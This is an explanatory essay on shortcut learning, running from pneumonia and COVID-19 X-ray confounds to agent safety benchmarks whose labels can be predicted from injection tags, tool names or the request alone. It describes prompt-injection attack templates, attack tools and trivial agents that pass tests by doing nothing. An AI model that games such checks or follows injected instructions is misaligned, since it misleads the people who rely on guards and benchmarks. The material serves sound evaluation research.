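In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. The rates differ partly because most of Mount Sinai's images show inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because the software that labeled Mount Sinai's reports also counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

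A network trained to identify the hospital system did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which often differs by site. But the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

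A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. It scores this high because Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the two hospitals' 15,868 pneumonia images (91%) but only 20% of their other images. The rule gives only two scores, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, (0.91 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.86, as it would for a yes-or-no guard.

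A network trained on pneumonia labels from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is inflated because the set includes many pairs of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, which the network can rank correctly by recognizing the hospital. This inflation accounts for most of the drop to 0.815 on Indiana's images, since the network did about as well there as on the Mount Sinai images.

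Images from a single hospital can also come from different sources. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colors. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images by hand. Using the department to predict pneumonia would improve a model's score on more of Mount Sinai's own images, so they recommend testing on images from a varied collection of other hospitals.

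### When every positive comes from one source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, few X-rays of infected patients were available, so many developers took their positive images from one new collection and negative images from an older one. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this near worst-case confounding. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

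Suppose a developer gathers 1,000 images in this way:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 500 | 0 |
| Source B | 0 | 500 |

The rule "positive if the image comes from A" classifies all 1,000 images correctly, including any random 200 the developer sets aside for testing. A rule based on the lungs that is right 90% of the time would score lower on both the training and test sets, so training that minimizes error favors the source rule.

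Suppose a clinic at source A uses the source rule on 100 new patients, ten of whom are infected. The rule labels all 100 as infected, so its accuracy is 10%. At source B, with the same number of patients and infections, it labels everyone healthy and is 90% accurate, although it misses all ten infections. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 at both sources.

The two empty cells cause the problem, because they leave no example in the data that contradicts the source rule. Neither collecting more images in the same way nor giving some examples more weight fills those cells. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular fix, training a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the sources, also fails here because the network would have to ignore whatever distinguishes the labels too.

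DeGrave and colleagues reproduced the practice of taking COVID-19-positive and negative chest X-rays from different sources. They used 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and the NIH's 112,120 images as negatives. The trained networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Valencia images, expecting the source to give away the label less because both classes came from one region. These networks also did much worse on outside data. The Valencia negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

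The researchers computed which pixels most influenced the networks' predictions, and these often included the left/right markers and the edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Both changes were far larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Because this test used only one pair of images, it shows that a marker can dominate a prediction but not how often that happens.

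DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. Half of it disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest may come from cues present in both datasets, such as the patient's sex or position. They did not measure how much these shared cues contribute, so "a minority" is partly an inference. Their warning that outside tests can miss such cues is well supported, because a cue that has the same relation to the label at the new hospital will not lower accuracy there. Similarly, a change of genre barely weakened the cues in MultiNLI.

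Later work found related faults in other COVID-19 data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one kind of cue. Sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Because each classifier tests for only one kind of cue, a negative result doesn't rule out others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models found by a review one year into the pandemic.

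Text datasets can also lack two of the four combinations of source and label. In HellaSwag, for example, humans wrote the correct endings and machines wrote the wrong ones. A later section describes records derived from AgentHarm in which each record's subset determines its label.

### Naming the dataset

One direct way to look for source cues is to train a classifier to predict which dataset an example comes from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) did this with 12 popular image datasets, using 1,000 training images from each. Their best classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Some of this accuracy came from the datasets' different aims, so they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 favored side views of cars, and ImageNet favored racing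 cars.

They then checked whether the differences affect recognition by training a classifier on one dataset to find images containing a car and testing it on six. The scores are average precision, which is 100 if every image with a car ranks above every image without one. A random ranking would score about 5 here.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
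| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

The average score was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they did not. Comparing scores along a row can mislead because some test sets are easier than others. For example, in the same experiment with people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets. Comparing scores down a column avoids this by keeping the test set fixed. In five of the six columns above, the best classifier is the one trained on the same dataset it is tested on, and in the PASCAL column that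 classifier is a close second.

Torralba and Efros suggest four reasons why image datasets differ. Collectors select different kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, annotators disagree about what a category includes, and datasets contain different negative examples, which define what "not a car" looks like. When the researchers tested detectors against negatives pooled from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets. The same problem could affect guards, since a safety dataset defines "safe" by the safe examples it includes.

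Later datasets are far larger and were meant to be more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the naming test on YFCC, CC and DataComp, which each contain between 12 million and a billion web images. They trained a modern network on a million images from each dataset, and it named the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. People who inspect a dataset by eye can therefore miss most of what distinguishes it.

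As a control, Liu and He also trained a network to tell apart three random samples from YFCC, and its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. The networks in the main test must therefore have found real differences between the datasets. These differences went beyond traces of file compression or color processing, since accuracy in that test was still 68.4% after the researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

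Across all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six, accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The four results below 80% all involve both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the Common Crawl web archive. Shared origin seems to affect accuracy more here than size or variety.

### Naming the model that wrote a passage

The equivalent test for text written by language models is to identify which model wrote a passage. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of prompts to five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% by chance. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found this task fairly easy.

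Much of the signal is in the choice of words. A simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words reached 85.5% accuracy. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy was still 88.9%. Formatting alone, such as headings and bold type, gave 73.1%.

They then had another language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers, and trained a new classifier on each set of rewrites. Accuracy was 91.4% on paraphrases, 91.8% on translations into Chinese and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. The classifiers must therefore rely partly on the content of an answer, such as how much detail it gives, and not only on its wording. A classifier trained on the original answers might do worse on paraphrases. But anyone who paraphrases a whole dataset to hide its origin, and then trains a guard on it, is training on the rewritten text, as these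 experiments did.

Models can also acquire these patterns from their training text. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, near the 50% expected by chance. A pool of generators with different names may be less varied than it appears if the models were trained on the same text.

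### When an identifiable source does harm

A high score on a naming test doesn't show that a dataset is faulty. YFCC, CC and DataComp come with no shared set of labels for their identity to predict. To see when the source matters, let a be the share of positive examples that come from source A, and b the share of negative examples that do. A classifier that recognizes the source perfectly, and uses nothing else, has a balanced accuracy of

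0.5 + (a − b) / 2, if a is at least b.

The result is 1 in the worked example, where a = 1 and b = 0, and about 0.86 for the two hospitals. If a equals b, the result is 0.5, however easy the source is to recognize.

Zech and colleagues tested this by building five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. The second column below shows the formula's result for each split, with the hospitals' roles swapped where the NIH has more cases.

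| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score from hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The hospitals supplied the same number of patients to every set, and only the link between hospital and diagnosis changed. When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals used for training, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates differed, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The rise is firmly established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

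An identifiable source is harmful only when it correlates with the label. Even then, the correlation may help a hospital where it persists, since a patient from a ward with more pneumonia is more likely to have it. The harm comes when developers take the score as evidence that the model can detect signs of the disease in the image, or use the model where the correlation no longer holds. Equalizing disease rates across sources removes only the cue from the source itself, and other cues may remain within each source.

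A naming test on agent safety data is therefore a reason to tabulate the label against each known source, including the generator, the tool environment and the original benchmark. If one model wrote all the safe trajectories and another all the unsafe ones, the table would have the same two empty cells as the COVID-19 data. If every generator wrote both classes in the same proportion, knowing which generator wrote a trajectory would not help predict its label, though a generator's style could still differ between safe and unsafe text. A later section covers a naming test on datasets of attack prompts.

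### Questions that can be answered without the image

In multimodal benchmarks, where a model answers questions about a picture or video, the text can contain cues to the answer as well as the image, especially when a program generates the questions from templates. For example, if the question is how tall a refrigerator is, a typical height will be close to right whichever kitchen the video shows.

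Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, propose a partial-input baseline for benchmarks that have no training set. They divide the test questions into parts, train a language model on the text and answers of all but one part, and test it on the remaining part, always without images. This training raised Qwen2-7B's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, both template-based benchmarks. The gain measures how much the model could improve by learning regularities from the benchmark's other questions.

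By contrast, training on the text of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, helped little. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. It presumably used general knowledge or inferred what the picture showed, as other models did when they saw answer options without the question.

Brown and colleagues also used their method to remove questions from VSI-Bench. On the smaller version, a fine-tuned model's score without the images fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the gap between its scores with and without images grew more than when the researchers removed the same share of questions at random.

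## Predicting agent safety labels without judging safety

A hypothesis-only baseline leaves out one of the two sentences the task requires. Agent safety records allow more drastic versions of this test. A record contains a request, a history, tool descriptions and a proposed action, and a researcher can withhold any of them. The simplest baseline uses nothing from the record and gives every example the same answer. Others use only the presence of a particular tag or the name of a tool. None of these baselines can judge an action in context, so their scores depend on how researchers built the data and which measure they chose.

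### Answering "unsafe" every time

Suppose a share p of the examples is unsafe, and a guard calls every example unsafe. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is p, which gives

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

This guard has an F1 of 0.67 if half of the examples are unsafe and 0.86 if three quarters are. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated this baseline for R-Judge. The release they used has 571 records, 301 of them unsafe (52.7%), so labeling every record unsafe gets an F1 of 0.690. Of the 21 language models they had judge the records, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

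Two other models in the same test show what F1 hides. The values marked "about" follow from the other reported figures.

| | Unsafe records caught | Safe records judged safe | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.702 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flags almost every record as unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm but misses nearly half of the unsafe records. Their F1 scores are almost the same, even though a developer would use the two models very differently.

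The baseline is even higher on the ToolSafe step records. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) rates each tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe, and its main results count controversial calls as unsafe. This makes 525 of the 731 steps from AgentHarm unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.836. The table compares this baseline with the eight guards tested in the paper, including its own, TS-Guard. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

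| Guard | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.863 | 0.772 |
| GPT-4o | 0.848 | 0.590 |
| *Always "unsafe"* | *0.836* | *0.500* |
| ShieldAgent | 0.826 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.802 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.589 | 0.614 |
| Safiron | 0.459 | 0.572 |

Half of the guards score lower on F1 than a baseline that always gives the same answer. GPT-4o and Safiron differ widely on F1 but have almost the same balanced accuracy, because GPT-4o flags most steps, whether safe or unsafe, and Safiron flags few. The top guard is TS-Guard on F1 and Llama Guard 3 on balanced accuracy.

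Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of ten simulated agents under attack, has another 5,237 test steps, 48% of them unsafe by the same count. The constant answer scores 0.653 on these steps, higher than seven of the eight guards. The exception is TS-Guard, which scores 0.948, but Mou and colleagues trained it partly on other ASB domains.

The constant answer's score also depends on what counts as unsafe. If the 315 controversial AgentHarm steps count as safe, the constant answer's F1 drops from 0.836 to 0.446. TS-Guard's drops from 0.902 to 0.559, and GPT-4o overtakes it with 0.639. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of unsafe examples, from which a reader can calculate the constant answer's F1.

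### Counting steps or counting tasks

The share of unsafe examples depends on whether each step or each interaction counts as one example. The 731 AgentHarm steps come from 197 interactions, each with one request. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps and the 125 benign ones average 1.65, so unsafe examples make up 72% of the steps but only 37% of the interactions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated TS-Guard's scores after giving every interaction the same total weight. They also tried one majority verdict per interaction.

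| Unit | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step counts once | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| Each interaction counts once | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.776 |
| One majority verdict per interaction | 0.716 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

The first two rows use the same TS-Guard verdicts but weight them differently, by step and by interaction. The reported figures imply that TS-Guard flags about 97% of the unsafe cases under either weighting, and correctly classifies 54% of the safe cases by step and 58% by interaction. This small improvement on safe cases raises its balanced accuracy. But safe cases carry much more weight by interaction, so false alarms count for more, and precision falls from 0.84 to about 0.57, which lowers F1.

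The change lowers the constant answer's F1 even more, from 0.836 to 0.535. TS-Guard's lead over this baseline grows from 0.07 to 0.18, so its lower F1 is the better result relative to the baseline.

The appropriate unit depends on the claim. Results by step show how often a guard will interrupt an agent, while results by interaction show how many users' tasks it will disrupt. The share of unsafe examples is unlikely to match ordinary use, whether counted by step or by interaction. If one step in a hundred were unsafe and TS-Guard kept its step-level detection and false-alarm rates, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

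Some of the harmful interactions may also combine several runs of the same task. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found repeated step numbers in 57 of the 72 harmful interactions and in none of the benign ones, and Mou and colleagues collected AgentHarm runs from three models.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

In tests of conduct, taking no action is the equivalent of giving the same answer to every question. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, includes some deliberately impossible tasks. For example, a customer may ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and decline. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, which should be unchanged in this case and would also be unchanged if the agent did nothing.

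Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that stops immediately. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with the 35% of airline tasks that an agent based on GPT-4o had passed. An agent that printed all the data passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because some tasks only require a certain piece of text to appear in the reply. The agent that stops immediately also looks perfectly reliable, since it passes the same tasks on every attempt.

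Zhu and colleagues therefore include reporting the results of trivial agents in their checklist for benchmark makers. They found no such results reported for OSWorld or KernelBench, two well-known benchmarks they reviewed.

Inaction is a bigger problem for safety tests, many of which define success as the absence of harm. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm's main score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models they compared on three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) but one of the lowest scores on a test of scientific knowledge. Some of its apparent safety may be incompetence, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

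Mou and colleagues used only AgentHarm's malicious requests when they tested guarded agents, so an agent that refused everything would have received a perfect score. For ASB, they also measured how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. They tested a GPT-4o agent against attackers who add instructions to the user's request. With TS-Guard as one of its checks, LlamaFirewall, a system that stops the agent when it detects a threat, cut the attacks' success rate from 82% to 5.5%, but it also cut completed user tasks from 12.5% to 2.75%. When TS-Guard instead gave the agent feedback and let it continue, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time and the agent completed 18.9% of user tasks. The two methods would have looked almost equally good if only attack rates had been measured.

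### Labels that follow from the request or the tool

Baselines given a small part of each record can do better than a constant answer, partly because Mou and colleagues used a different labelling rule for each source in ToolSafe.

For AgentHarm, they rated every tool call under a benign request as safe and every call under a malicious request as controversial or unsafe. One malicious request asks the agent to fabricate a video of two politicians and post it as real. Making the video is rated controversial and posting it is rated unsafe, so both count as unsafe in the main results. When a benign request asks for a nature video, calls to the same tools are rated safe. The binary label therefore depends only on the request, and a guard could label every step correctly without identifying which one is harmful.

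As a result, the file a step comes from determines its label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger confirmed that, across all 731 steps, every step in the "harmful" subset is labeled unsafe and every step in the "benign" subset is labeled safe. The COVID-19 X-rays had the same pattern, with all the positive images coming from one source. But a guard may not see the name of the subset, in which case it could exploit the pattern only if the text differed between the subsets, such as in the style of the requests.

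For AgentDojo, a step is labeled unsafe if it serves the attacker's goal and changes the environment, for example by sending money. Mou and colleagues excluded steps that served the attacker without changing anything, such as looking up a balance, because their effects were ambiguous. Two cues can therefore help predict the label without judging safety. An agent can act on injected text only after reading it, so the text appears in the history of every unsafe step. Every unsafe step also uses a tool that changes something, and the names of such tools tend to start with verbs like "send" or "delete". The excluded steps were the ones most likely to weaken the correlation between these verbs and the unsafe label.

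In ASB, the label depends only on which tool the agent calls. A call to an attack tool counts as unsafe in the main results, and a call to a normal tool counts as safe. About half of the attack tools have openly malicious names or descriptions. One, DestructiveMaintenance, is described as working "without detection". A tool's position may be another cue. In the published examples, which all come from a counselling agent, the attack tool is the last of the three available tools. There are too few examples to tell whether this holds throughout ASB, but a program could check it in minutes.

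### A tag, eleven verbs and a list of tools

Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured how well such cues predict the 1,220 AgentDojo labels, of which 352 are unsafe. This is the first level of their audit, and it does not test whether any guard uses the cues.

AgentDojo's attack templates wrap the injected text in tags with the word "INFORMATION". These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags every step with the tags therefore catches all the unsafe steps and wrongly flags 37% of the safe ones.

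A stricter rule also requires the current tool's name to start with one of 11 verbs, such as "send", "delete" or "update". It misses ten unsafe steps but halves the false alarms, to about 159. Demirkiran and Ernstberger fixed the list of verbs after an initial look at the data, so the rule's score may be slightly inflated.

Their third baseline is a lookup table that records whether each tool's calls are usually safe or unsafe. They filled it in from four fifths of the interactions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every step. Calls to 40 of the 51 tools always have the same label, and these tools account for 776 steps.

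The table below compares these baselines with three of the guards that Mou and colleagues tested on the same steps. The balanced accuracies for the guards and the tags-only rule are again calculated from reported figures.

| Baseline or guard | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0.448 | 0.500 |
| Tags in the history | 0.687 | 0.815 |
| Tags and one of 11 verbs | 0.802 | 0.894 |
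| Tool lookup | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.723 | 0.834 |
| TS-Guard | 0.862 | 0.911 |

A rule that looks only for the tags beats six of the eight guards on both measures. A rule that also looks for the verbs beats all of them except TS-Guard, and the lookup beats TS-Guard too. That last comparison isn't quite fair, because the lookup learned from AgentDojo labels and TS-Guard didn't. Still, a high score on these steps is weak evidence that a guard can judge an action in context, because rules that can't do so also score highly.

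Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue that the tags carry relevant information, because they mark text from an untrusted source and an agent that has just read such text is at greater risk. A sensible guard should therefore take the tags into account. They don't conclude that the benchmark is broken. The tags are closer to the regularity that "The campaign was sentient" is usually false than to GPT-4's tendency to mention swimming pools.

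This defence applies more to what the tags indicate than to the tags themselves, which are part of the attack template and could be left out by a real attacker. Without the tags, a guard that had learned to recognize instructions from outsiders would still work, but one that had learned to look for the word "INFORMATION" would not, even though both would do equally well on steps where the tags are present.

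### What the lookup loses in a new domain

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether the lookup works on an environment it wasn't built from. They filled in the table from three of AgentDojo's four environments, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each environment. The lookup's F1 fell from 0.901 to 0.495 and its balanced accuracy from 0.925 to 0.658.

Most of the fall comes from tools the lookup never saw in training. The bank's tools are mostly absent from the travel agency, and only 211 of the 1,220 steps (17.3%) use a tool that also appears in another environment. For an unfamiliar tool, the lookup predicts the more common label in its training data, which was always "safe".

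| Tool in the held-out step | Steps | Unsafe steps | Unsafe steps caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in another environment | 211 | 143 | 137 | 64 | 0.508 |
| Not seen before | 1,009 | 209 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

But the lookup also fails on familiar tools. It labels almost all of these steps unsafe, and its F1 of 0.80 is slightly lower than the 0.81 a constant answer would get. A general-purpose tool can serve the user in one environment and the attacker in another, so its usual label in one is a poor guide to its label in the other. A larger set of shared tools wouldn't necessarily have made the lookup work.

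Holding out an environment wouldn't expose reliance on the tags in the same way, because the attack templates put them in all four environments, much as MultiNLI's cues appeared in every genre. To test for that reliance, a researcher would have to hold out the attack template or change the tags.

### The same call in different contexts

High scores for simple rules don't show that guards use those rules. TS-Guard doesn't rely only on the tags, because it wrongly flags 64 of the 868 safe AgentDojo steps, whereas a guard that did would flag 321. It also can't have memorized the usual labels of AgentDojo's tools, because its training data came from ASB and AgentAlign.

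Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked for more direct evidence in the AgentHarm steps. They grouped steps that called the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring differences in formatting, and kept the groups that contained both safe and unsafe steps. This left 16 groups, with 69 steps in total from 39 interactions. A guard that scored only the call would have to give every step in a group the same score.

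TS-Guard's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.922 for the unsafe steps and 0.413 for the safe ones, with each group weighted equally. The unsafe steps had the higher average in 11 groups and tied with the safe ones in the other five. Six other guards also gave the unsafe steps higher scores on average. The name of the tool and its arguments therefore can't fully explain the guards' verdicts.

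The result is encouraging, but the 16 groups are a small part of the data. The average score of 0.413 for safe steps is also still high, because any score above zero counts as a block. The test doesn't show which part of the context made the difference. In AgentHarm, the label follows from the request, so TS-Guard may have responded to a request's malicious intent or to wording that malicious requests in the dataset tend to share. AgentHarm also contains no injected text, so the test has no bearing on the tags in AgentDojo.

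As with hypothesis-only baselines, predictable labels mean a guard could take a shortcut but don't show that it does. To find out, a researcher has to change the cue while keeping the action and its context the same, and see whether the guard's verdict changes.

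## Testing whether a model relies on a cue

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average error over the training examples. That average is the same whether the model reaches a correct answer by judging the context or by spotting a stock phrase, so if a cue predicts the labels, training does little to make the model learn anything harder. The model often learns a decision rule that relies on the cue instead of the construct, which researchers call shortcut learning.

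Consider again a phrase that agrees with the label 95% of the time. Suppose that training uses the common cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct label. A model that knows nothing gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If a model reads only the phrase and trusts it 95%, its average loss is

−0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 = 0.199

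The phrase alone has removed 71% of the loss. The model could remove the rest by judging the context, but it would have to combine many pieces of information. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the one example in twenty where the phrase is misleading, and a large model can memorize those exceptions or handle them with a second cue.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes how a model trained on MultiNLI could come to rely on word overlap. The model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In the training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could keep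 the overlap rule and add another for negation, which would leave 128 exceptions in a training set of 392,702 examples.

### A significance test for single words

Before testing a model, researchers need to know which cues the data contains. PMI ranks words by how strongly they go with a label, but it overrates rare words unless someone adjusts the counts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that takes frequency into account. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as a word, should carry any information about the label. For each word, they then measure how far the data departs from this ideal:

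z* = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. p₀ is 1/2 for two balanced labels and 1/3 for SNLI's three labels.

As an invented example, suppose an agent safety dataset has equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories. The word "urgently" occurs in 400 of them, and 240 of those are unsafe. Then p̂ = 0.6 and

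z* = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.1 / 0.025 = 4.0

The observed share is four standard errors above the expected one. For a word chosen in advance, this would be strong evidence, since chance alone would produce it about once in 30,000 times. But anyone who tests a whole vocabulary should expect a few such results by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which requires a z* of about 4.96. "Urgently" would fall short of that threshold. If the word occurred 1,600 times with the same 60% share, its z* would be 8.0, well above the threshold, although its PMI would be unchanged.

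They also model how such a link arises. Suppose a writer starts from unbiased examples but discards a share r of the safe ones that contain a certain word. A remaining example that contains the word is then labeled unsafe with probability 1 / (2 − r). Discarding a third of them produces the 60% in the example above. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't move that figure toward 50%, but it does make the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

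In SNLI, the test flagged far more words than earlier analyses had. Many are common words that appear slightly more often with one label than with the others. The two with the highest scores for "neutral" are "for" and "to", which fits the crowd workers' habit of adding a purpose to make a sentence neutral.

To test whether models learn these slight leanings, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, which confirms that it had learned the associations. But a one-word input is very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, and the model may give a word much less weight in a full sentence.

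Their claim that every such correlation is spurious is harder to accept in general. A film review containing "amazing" probably is positive, and they agree that a system meant only to sort reviews should use that fact. They object to treating the resulting score as evidence of understanding. In agent safety data, the test would flag both "delete" and any stock phrase, and someone would still have to decide which of them a guard should consider.

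### HANS: examples on which a shortcut must fail

A model may score low on difficult examples because it uses a shortcut or merely because the examples are difficult. McCoy and colleagues designed a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to distinguish these explanations. It targets three rules that a natural language inference model might learn. In each example below, the rule wrongly predicts "entailment".

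| Rule: the premise entails any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| made up of its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit within it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

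For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates for which the rule gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. A program then filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, for 30,000 examples in all. A model that guesses would be right about half the time on both kinds of template, while one that follows the rule would get nearly everything right on the first kind and nearly everything wrong on the second. Difficulty alone can't easily produce that second pattern.

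The test covered four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was among the best at the time and scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT did somewhat better than the others on two of the rules, but still far worse than chance. It always treated sentences like "The doctor saw the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer saw the doctor".

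Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, averaging 76% against the 92% that another study had found for MultiNLI. Their accuracy was about the same whether the correct answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were not following the shortcut rules that HANS is designed to detect. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

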